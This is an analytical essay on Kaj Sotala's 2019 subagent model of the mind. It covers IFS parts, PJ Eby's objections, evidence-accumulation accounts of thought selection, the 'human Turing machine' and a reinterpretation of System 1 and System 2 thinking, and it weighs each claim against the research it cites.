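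In the March post he connected the votes to the brain using a theory by Redgrave and others, in which many brain systems send competing bids to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. Protectors' bids count for more because avoiding past catastrophes is so important. The theory supports competition between systems better than anything in Dehaene's book does, but it doesn't show that the competition has to go through consciousness. Sotala's example is someone who checks their phone out of habit before remembering that they meant to stop. If every action needs an intention that stays in the workspace, that person must have had a conscious intention without noticing it.

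### Introspective awareness and blending

Sotala had explained how this is possible in *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending* on 2 March. He argues that people can be aware of something without being aware that they are aware of it. If a robot's workspace contains "It's raining outside", every subagent receives this as a plain fact. If it instead contains "Sensor 62 is reporting that it's raining outside", the workspace shows where the belief came from, so other subagents can question it. One that knows about sensors can respond that sensor 62 is reliable 38% of the time, and another can combine the two messages and conclude that the chance of rain is 38%. That last step is a shortcut, because the chance of rain also depends on how often it rains.

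Sotala attributes this in people to introspective awareness, an idea he took from the meditation manual *The Mind Illuminated*. One subagent tracks some of the recent contents of consciousness and sends summaries back to the workspace. "I am a bad person" then becomes "a moment ago there was the thought that I am a bad person", which is much easier to doubt.

IFS uses the term "blending" for the lack of such distance. Someone fully blended with their anger at a friend sees the friend as a horrible person. If they are partially blended, they suspect that they are being unfair but still speak sharply. Once they have unblended, nearly all the angry thoughts come labelled as the view of one subagent. IFS has its own ways of adding the label, such as picturing the part as a figure standing some distance away.

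Sotala uses the same idea to explain the "Self", which IFS describes as a calm, curious and compassionate true self beneath all the parts. He had found this the least believable piece of IFS. He proposes that the Self is the state a mind returns to when no subagent has a disproportionate share of the votes, rather than another subagent. A reader later raised the good objection that therapists ask clients to unblend from anger but not from calm, so the procedure itself may produce the Self.

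The psychologist Susan Blackmore rejects the idea of a stream of consciousness, which this account assumes. She had her students ask themselves many times a day, "Am I conscious now?" They always seemed to be conscious when they asked, but grew less and less sure that they had been conscious the moment before. Blackmore concludes that nothing in the brain is either in or out of consciousness, and that people make up a stream afterwards whenever something prompts them to look for one. She also cites change blindness, in which people miss a large change to a picture because they were not looking at that spot when it changed. If she is right, subagents have no workspace to compete over.

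Sotala agrees that people construct their answers to her question partly on the spot, but he thinks they lack a memory of having been conscious. If a robot is aware of the rain at one step and of its battery at the next, and no subagent stores the first fact, the robot can't tell later that it was aware of the rain. Similarly, someone may see a detail in a picture before and after it changes, yet miss the change because they kept no record of the first look. When Sotala began checking during walks what had just been on his mind, he found that he normally forgot roughly 95% of his thoughts.

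The students' reports can't settle this, because a forgotten experience and one that never happened would leave them equally unsure. Dehaene's masking experiments help Sotala more, because the sharp difference in brain activity between seen and unseen words is hard to reconcile with Blackmore's claim that nothing is in or out of consciousness. But those experiments used words and pictures on a screen, so Blackmore could still be right about a stray thought on a walk.

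### Eby's objection

In October 2019 PJ Eby, a long-time LessWrong commenter who helps clients change their behaviour and emotional reactions, argued that Sotala's model did not need subagents. He objected that dividing a person into smaller agents is not an explanation, because agency is what needs explaining. He did not deny that people behave as the model describes.

Eby had a shorter account that explained the exile, the firefighter and the manager through ordinary learning alone. Some experiences are so painful that people are unwilling to have them again, or even to consider that they might. Anything that keeps such an experience out of mind brings relief, which reinforces whatever they did to get it. Depending on their history, they learn to deny things, to distract themselves, or to adopt a long-term goal such as becoming so perfect that nobody will ever reject them.

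Sotala objected that simple reinforcement would not predict someone who dreads losing social standing but keeps doing things that make them lose it. Eby answered that it would, because immediate relief affects learning more than later harm does, as in addiction, and nothing in the learning process makes a person's habits consistent with one another.

Eby also criticized Sotala's description of subagents as things that "try" to prevent or achieve something by sending objects to consciousness. He asked when they try and how they know what to try, and found no answer. This is a little harsh, since Sotala does say what the robot's fear model and manager learn from. But he doesn't say how a manager comes up with a distraction to vote for, and much of managers' apparent cleverness is in doing that.

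Eby also objected to the number of parts. Sotala's March post describes Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. One protector makes him say yes to every request. When this leaves him overwhelmed, he develops a second, which keeps him away from people who might ask for something, and then a third, which makes him exhausted and depressed so that he has an acceptable excuse. Eby thought it simpler to assume a few general mechanisms, such as signalling distress or punishing oneself, along with learned rules about when to use them. With ten fears and four ways of responding, a model with a separate part for each combination needs forty parts, while Eby's needs ten learned triggers and four mechanisms.

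As evidence from practice, Eby also said that critical inner voices can often be disrupted by making them sound squeaky or seductive without changing the words, which would be odd if an agent that wanted to criticise were behind them. He also thought that explaining behaviour by parts rules nothing out, since one can invent a part that wants any behaviour.

### Sotala's reply

Sotala replied that an agent and a set of rules can be two descriptions of the same thing. In his thermostat example, people will predict the same behaviour whether they call the thermostat an agent or a rule for switching the heating.

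Sotala thought it was useful to describe subagents as agents when their goals interact. A parliament can be treated as one agent, but knowing what its members want and what deals they make helps to predict its decisions. He gave a version of the stove example with three subagents, "cook", "masochist" and "safety". Safety doesn't care about cookies, but it learns to vote for making them because this keeps the masochist from poking the stove. An alliance between safety and cook is a convenient way to describe this. Sotala conceded that a purely mechanistic account would make the same predictions, and he claimed only that people often find the agent description easier to reason with.

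Eby used Sotala's thermostat example against him, arguing that someone who thinks of a thermostat as wanting a warm house will be confused when an ice cube under it makes it misbehave, while someone who thinks about the sensor will not. Sotala answered that neither he nor Eby would make this mistake, just as biologists can talk about evolution "selecting" a trait without being misled. This defence is weaker when applied to minds, because people know how thermostats work but mostly don't know how their own minds work, so they have much less knowledge to correct them when the metaphor goes wrong.

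By the end of the month, Sotala had accepted most of the theoretical criticism. He agreed that breaking a mind into subpersonalities does not reduce it to simpler mechanisms. He said his January wording, which described the subagents themselves as learning, had slightly misled even him, and he wondered about renaming the series. He still considered voting a fair description of noisy competition between brain networks, although he had moved on in August to a model based on accumulating evidence.

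They continued to disagree about whether talk of parts helps people. Another participant had often met people at workshops who thought that a stupid part of them was refusing to work. When he suggested that this part might be intelligent and have a point, some realised that they hated their jobs. Eby said he could get the same result without mentioning parts, by asking people to imagine working harder and notice how they felt. He feared that clients who get used to thinking in parts have to be weaned off it later. Both men relied on their own experience with people, not on a controlled comparison.

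The two views may differ on one factual point. According to IFS, a manager or firefighter can give up its job and take on a healthier one. In Eby's account, the mechanism for self-punishment can never learn to do anything else, and a person can only learn to use it less or aim it elsewhere. But a person who had stopped attacking themselves and begun giving themselves sensible advice would fit either description, so it's not obvious how to test which is right.

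### Sotala's later view of parts

Sotala's later statements are closer to Eby's view, though he kept using the language of parts. He said in a 2022 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How many minds do you have?*, that there is no clear-cut difference between one agent whose goals shift with the situation and many subagents. He also did not know how to count subagents. If good and bad memories of meditating pull someone in different directions, each memory might be a subagent, or each cluster of related memories, or the memory system as a whole. The host, Spencer Greenberg, compared this to asking how many algorithms a computer program contains, and Sotala agreed.

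Sotala wrote in *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”* (June 2022) that parts are more than a metaphor but less literal than IFS books suggest. He described them as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times. They are connected to the workspace and affect what enters it, according to rules that are partly innate and partly learned.

Sotala's example is an IFS case study of a "confuser" part, which distracts a person from unpleasant thoughts. He thinks the person probably once happened to become confused while uncomfortable, the confusion pushed the discomfort out of the workspace, and the brain learned to repeat the response. He doesn't believe that the brain contains a being that wants to confuse the person. This explanation is nearly the same as the one Eby would give.

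Sotala keeps more of IFS than Eby would. He suggests the brain stores such a pattern with a partial "snapshot" of its state at the time, so someone who learned the trick at six is in a sense talking to a six-year-old when they talk to the confuser. He also thinks the therapy works better when people treat their parts as if they were real people, because being kind to a lonely six-year-old adds an experience of care to a memory that had none. He presents the snapshot as his own interpretation and cites no study for either idea. About a year later, a reader asked whether his views had changed, and he replied that his model had become more detailed but that he still agreed with the general picture.

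In this account, the rest of the brain can't correct a learned pattern while it remains local. When therapy brings the pattern into the workspace, other systems can respond with information they hold, such as a better way of dealing with discomfort, and the rule that triggers the confusion may change. Sotala admits that he doesn't fully understand how this happens, but the process doesn't depend on calling the pattern a subagent. Eby's explanation also relies on a difference between what is conscious and what people have learned to keep out of consciousness.

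## August 2019: how thoughts are selected, and how blind spots form

Sotala's imaginary robot of January 2019 chose its thoughts by lottery, a rule he had not taken from brain research. On 6 August, in *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots*, he replaced the lottery with a mechanism from decision research, in which possible next thoughts gather support until one has enough to be selected. He used this mechanism to explain how people suppress emotions without noticing, why some inner arguments keep repeating without resolution, and why people can't see some of their own mistakes.

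### How evidence adds up to a decision

Psychologists have developed models of this kind since the 1960s, and one of the most common is the diffusion decision model. Its standard example is a person who has to say which way some dots on a screen are moving. Each moment of watching gives the person a little unreliable evidence, which goes into a running total. They answer when the total reaches a limit. The model has four parameters:

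- The decision threshold is the amount of evidence the person needs before choosing.
- The starting point is where the total begins, which is closer to one answer if the person is biased towards it.
- The drift rate is the average amount of evidence the person gains per unit of time. It is higher when the motion is easier to see.
- The non-decision time is the part of the reaction time that has nothing to do with deciding, such as the time it takes to press a button.

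With these four numbers, researchers can fit both the choices people make and how long they take. For example, people slow down after a mistake, or after an experimenter falsely tells them they are doing worse than others, and researchers model this slowdown as a higher threshold.

Some neurons behave much as the model suggests. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments in which monkeys watched moving dots and looked in the direction the dots were moving. Neurons in a parietal area called LIP fired increasingly fast as the monkey watched, and the monkey moved its eyes when the firing rate reached a certain level. This level was the same for easy and hard displays, but the neurons took longer to reach it when the display was hard.

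It is less obvious why someone needs time to choose between an apple and a chocolate bar, since looking at them for longer reveals nothing new. Sotala takes his answer from the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy, who proposed in 2016 that the evidence comes from memory. The person recalls how each snack tasted, how they felt afterwards, and perhaps their grandmother's apple pie, and each memory adds to the evidence. Shadlen and Shohamy suggested that this takes time because memories from different parts of the brain have to pass one after another through a few narrow connections to the neurons that add up the evidence.

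Later work gives this proposal some support. *A Neural Decision Signal during Internal Sampling from Working Memory in Humans* reports that a brain signal seen in perceptual decisions also varies with how quickly people act on something they are holding in mind. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* reports that people choosing from memory compare options in a way that favours those they remember more vividly.

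### The human Turing machine

Dehaene wanted to know how the brain links such decisions into a calculation. In the lecture slides *Putting neurons in culture* (2006), he drew on Alan Turing's work. In 1936, Turing described an abstract machine that calculates by reading and writing one symbol at a time. He based it on a person working with paper, and assumed that the person is aware of only one symbol at any moment. During the Second World War, he also devised a procedure for adding up evidence until it reaches a threshold. Dehaene suggested that the brain does both, gathering evidence within each step and passing a definite result to the next. He cautioned that the resemblance to a Turing machine might be superficial.

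Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, developed this into a theory based on production rules, which are if-then rules that respond to something in working memory and change what is there. Each rule has its own group of neurons, which gathers evidence from what the person currently sees and remembers. The first group to reach its threshold fires, and its rule may then store or remove an item, retrieve a memory, shift attention or start a movement. This changes the evidence from working memory or the senses, and the groups compete again.

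Sotala's example is multiplying 12 by 13 in one's head. With some details filled in, it might go like this:

1. Working memory contains "12 × 13" and the intention to solve it. These support several rules, and a rule for splitting up the 13 wins, leaving "12 × 10" and "12 × 3".
2. "12 × 10" triggers a well-practised multiplication rule, which replaces it with 120.
3. While 120 stays in memory, the same rule replaces "12 × 3" with 36.
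4. With nothing left to multiply, 120 and 36 give the most support to a rule for addition, which replaces them with 156.
5. The intention to solve the problem and the number 156 together trigger a rule for saying the answer.

An unrelated thought can win any of these competitions, which is how people lose their place. Sotala calls this whole arrangement of brain circuits a "neural Turing machine", a name machine-learning researchers use for an artificial neural network that learns to use an external memory.

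Two simulations showed that networks of neurons could work this way. *The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) modelled the delay in people's responses to the second of two signals in quick succession. The network processed both signals at once in its sensory areas, but a "router" had to connect each signal to the right response. The router could handle only one signal at a time, so the second waited in memory. Neurons that represented the current task controlled which connections the router could make, so the network did not respond to even a strong signal if it was irrelevant. The researchers estimated that each step in such a chain of operations takes 100 to 500 milliseconds.

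In the 2013 simulation, Zylberberg and colleagues had a network count from 2 to 6 using six rules. One looked up the next number and another stored it as the current count. The others cleared leftover activity, refreshed the memory of the final number before it faded, checked whether the count had reached it, and stopped the count. When the researchers tried to combine the first two rules, the network ran through the numbers out of control. A second network rearranged coloured blocks into a target order.

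The researchers set every parameter in the networks by hand and left learning for future work. Learning is the part Sotala needs most, because he wants to explain how a mind comes to favour some thoughts and avoid others. He therefore adds a step in which rules that led to good results gain influence.

### Watching people run a program

Dehaene has continued to develop the idea in *Symbols and mental programs*, where he, Al Roumi and colleagues propose that humans have several internal languages, comparable to computer languages, for domains such as mathematics and music. The masked-digit experiments in his 2014 book had already suggested that people need consciousness to pass the result of one operation to another.

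Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with programs in replay*, recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 29 people as they ran short programs in their heads. Over two days, the participants had learned how 12 objects led to one another and what each one did to a cartoon face. For example, a newspaper might mean "swap the hat and go to the spaceship", and the spaceship might mean "go to the piano if the hat is a fedora, otherwise to the key". In the scanner, they saw a starting object and a face and had up to 20 seconds to work out the rest.

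While participants were thinking, their brains reactivated the objects on the correct path in sequence, about 80 milliseconds apart, but only on trials they later answered correctly. A trace of each object's operation appeared with the object, and when the operation changed the face, a trace of the new feature followed 110 to 120 milliseconds later.

This is good evidence that the brain represents a step, its operation and its result in close succession, but weaker evidence for the human Turing machine. The sequences ran mostly backwards and faster than the 100 to 500 milliseconds per step that Zylberberg and colleagues assumed. Veselic and colleagues interpret them as samples of possible partial solutions, and say they have not proved that the sequences cause the reasoning. The analyses also don't test whether rules race to a threshold.

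### What Sotala added and changed

Sotala treats the production rules as subagents, or as the means by which subagents act. A manager that keeps someone away from an unpleasant thought is then one or more rules that detect the thought coming and put something else in working memory. This partly answers an objection Eby raised two months later, that Sotala never explained how a subagent knows what to try, and it also makes the word "subagent" less necessary.

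He also splits the accumulators into two levels. When one rule wins the race, its rivals seem to lose their accumulated support, as they did in the 2013 simulation. But someone choosing a snack has to add up evidence across many separate memories. Sotala therefore suggests that one process selects thoughts and starts afresh each time, while a higher one selects physical actions and keeps its total as thoughts come and go. He acknowledges that Zylberberg and colleagues describe no such levels and that some of their rules trigger movements directly.

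Another LessWrong writer, Hazard, proposed in *Neural Basis for Global Workspace Theory* that the higher level is in the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia have several parallel channels, and Hazard thought they could approve an obviously good action without waiting for the workspace. Sotala added the suggestion to his post. Neuroscientists have evidence that the basal ganglia take part in accumulating evidence for decisions. But Hazard, who called *Neural Basis* "intense amateur neuroscience", cites no experiment for the more specific claim that they keep a total while conscious thoughts change.

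Unlike the January model, the two-level model lets evidence reach the higher level without becoming conscious, although conscious evidence counts for much more. This makes it easier to explain why people check their phones out of habit.

People who practise IFS report that different parts come with different bodily sensations. Sotala wonders whether the strength of a sensation shows how active a subagent is, which would let the brain work out which subagents to reward when things go well. He calls this "mostly pure speculation".

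Replacing the lottery with a race changes the model's predictions. If one thought has 6 votes and another has 4, the weaker one wins the lottery 40% of the time but never wins a race without noise. With noise, it sometimes wins, and a close race takes longer than a one-sided one, whereas every lottery draw takes one step. Procrastination also needs a different explanation. If the higher level keeps its total, a single distraction no longer undoes the progress towards an action, so the manager has to permanently block the thoughts that support the action or supply evidence against it.

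Sotala also relaxed his claim that consciousness contains a single object. In August, he described working memory as containing several items that support rules at the same time, and he treated working memory and consciousness as nearly the same thing, while admitting that this isn't strictly correct. Yet in September he repeated that subagents can jointly attend to only one object at a time.

The 2013 simulation suggests a way to reconcile these statements. It stored numbers in temporarily strengthened connections, without ongoing activity, and made a number available to the rest of the network only when a rule required it. On this view, someone can have 120 and 36 in working memory while being conscious of only one of them. The two terms would then not be interchangeable, and Sotala would have to say whether an item that is stored but not conscious can support a rule.

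### Silenced emotions

In his January post, Sotala mostly described exiles as painful memories. IFS also allows other parts to be exiled, and the new model can explain how this might happen. Suppose someone's anger often gets them into trouble. Any rule that changes the contents of working memory before the angry response gathers enough support will prevent some of that trouble, so the brain learns to use the rule more often. Eventually the person hardly ever gets angry and doesn't know why.

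Sotala's main example is a story from Hazard's *How to Ignore Your Emotions (while also thinking you're awesome at emotions)*. On a childhood camping trip, the person in charge of food forgot half of it, and there was only milk for breakfast. Hazard was upset, decided to stop being upset, and felt proud when it worked. Looking back, Hazard thought the feeling had persisted but stopped reaching consciousness. Years of this left Hazard busy and cheerful during the week but vaguely miserable on weekends, for no apparent reason.

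In Sotala's explanation, the response rewarded Hazard by ending an unpleasant feeling and by giving the satisfaction of being good with emotions. With practice, it became so automatic that it blocked even the first hint of a feeling, leaving Hazard nothing to notice. This is a plausible account of how a person could fail to notice their own habit. It is very close to Eby's account of learning through relief, and it doesn't require a subagent that wants Hazard to be calm.

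### Two subagents that keep interrupting

The model is most specific about inner conflict. Sotala describes someone deciding whether to rely on a friend in a risky venture. Subagent A points out that they need allies, while subagent B points out that the friend seems untrustworthy and betrayal would be terrible. If A could present all its evidence, the total might reach the threshold before B had a turn, so B interrupts. A then has the same reason to interrupt B. The person feels pulled back and forth and can't decide until they commit to hearing both sides before choosing.

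Sotala gives no numbers, but invented ones show what this explanation depends on. Let the total be the evidence for trusting the friend minus the evidence against, with limits at plus and minus 12, and let each turn move it by 5. If A speaks without interruption, the total goes to 5, 10 and 15, and A wins on its third turn. If they alternate, it goes to 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and they never reach a decision. (With some noise, the total would eventually drift past a limit, so the conflict would be long rather than endless.)

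If each side instead has its own counter, with a limit of 12, both counters are at 10 after four turns, and on the fifth A reaches 15 and wins. Interrupting delays the decision but doesn't prevent it, and A wins only because it went first. So the deadlock requires either a running difference or counters that inhibit each other, for example if each turn also subtracts 5 from the other side's counter. Sotala mentions inhibition as a possibility but doesn't say that his explanation needs it.

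A running difference is a reasonable assumption, since the diffusion model in *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* adds up relative evidence for one option over the other. But it is hard to confirm from people's choices alone, because accumulation models with very different mechanisms can predict similar choices, as O’Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018) note in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*.

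The commitment to hear both sides in effect suspends the limits for a while. Suppose A has three points and B has four, each worth 5. With the limits in place, A could win before the person heard any of B's points. Without them, the total ends at −5, which favours B but falls short of −12. The person has avoided a hasty decision, but must now accept a lower threshold or look for more evidence.

People seem able to put off a decision in this way. Gluth, Rieskamp and Büchel (2013), in *Deciding Not to Decide*, had participants buy or reject fictitious stocks and argued that people sometimes postpone the choice and stop accumulating evidence for a time, which standard models don't allow for. Sotala's model is slightly different because its subagents must keep accumulating evidence while the choice is on hold.

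This is the only one of his applications for which he cites experimental research. He quotes a 2019 review in which Ian Roberts and Cendri Hutcherson write that negative information attracts attention and that people give more weight in their decisions to whatever they attend to. That could explain why the thought of betrayal interrupts other thoughts, but it doesn't show that one subagent interrupts another to stop it from winning. Sotala bases that claim on what he and others have noticed in themselves.

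### Blind spots that protect themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about "cached thoughts", beliefs that people pick up once and never reconsider. Sotala thinks the problem goes deeper, because the process that decides which thoughts are worth reconsidering also relies on old judgments of their value. If doubting a belief once felt bad or led nowhere, the brain gives such doubts little support, and they lose out to other thoughts before reaching awareness, so the person never finds out whether they would be useful now.

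Someone who suppresses their emotions, for example, may notice that they rarely feel bad and conclude that they handle emotions well. This is a pleasant thought, so less flattering explanations don't come to mind. If a friend suggests one, the person may become annoyed, or indifferent if annoyance would look suspicious, and stop thinking about the suggestion before weighing it as evidence. Sotala adds that other beliefs build on an old mistake, but that strong enough evidence from outside can force a correction.

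This follows from the model if the brain does select thoughts by their past rewards, but Sotala cites no study of whether it does. The idea is also easy to misuse. A person who feels fine and is annoyed when others doubt it may have a blind spot, or may be right about how they feel. Telling which requires evidence that doesn't depend on what the person notices about their feelings at the time, such as Hazard's miserable weekends.

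### System 2 without a second system

In September 2019 Sotala applied the model to the distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive thinking, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate thinking. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* had popularised these terms. In *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, Sotala argues that slow thinking consists largely of fast steps connected through working memory.

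He starts from a criticism made within psychology, that the features people associate with each system don't reliably go together. A skilled typist, for example, types on purpose without consciously monitoring each keystroke. When people hear that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, nearly all of them first think that the ball costs 10 cents. This wrong answer (the right one is 5 cents) comes to mind involuntarily, but only because they intend to solve the problem. Keith Stanovich, who coined the two terms, has since dropped them in favour of "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing. He and Jonathan Evans define Type 2 as thinking that uses working memory to reason about hypothetical situations without confusing them with reality.

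Sotala connects this definition to the human Turing machine. To work out 17 × 24, someone may first calculate 10 × 24, which feels automatic, while keeping the original problem in mind to know what remains. To check that this wasn't specific to arithmetic, he went through the first ten examples of System 2 in Kahneman's book. Counting the letter "a" on a page, for instance, combines automatic recognition of the letter with a rule for adding one to a count in working memory. He based these breakdowns mostly on introspection and was unsure about some of them, such as the one for searching one's memory to identify a strange sound.

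If he is right, slow thinking is not inherently rational. People can learn a rule that corrects a known error, but they can just as well learn a bad one, such as replacing 4 with 5 whenever they work out 2 + 2. The choice of which rule to apply also happens outside awareness, so there is no separate reasoning self that oversees the rest of the mind. One reader wrote that the old distinction had long served as "scientific validation" for being harsh and controlling towards themselves, and that Sotala's series had helped them give it up.
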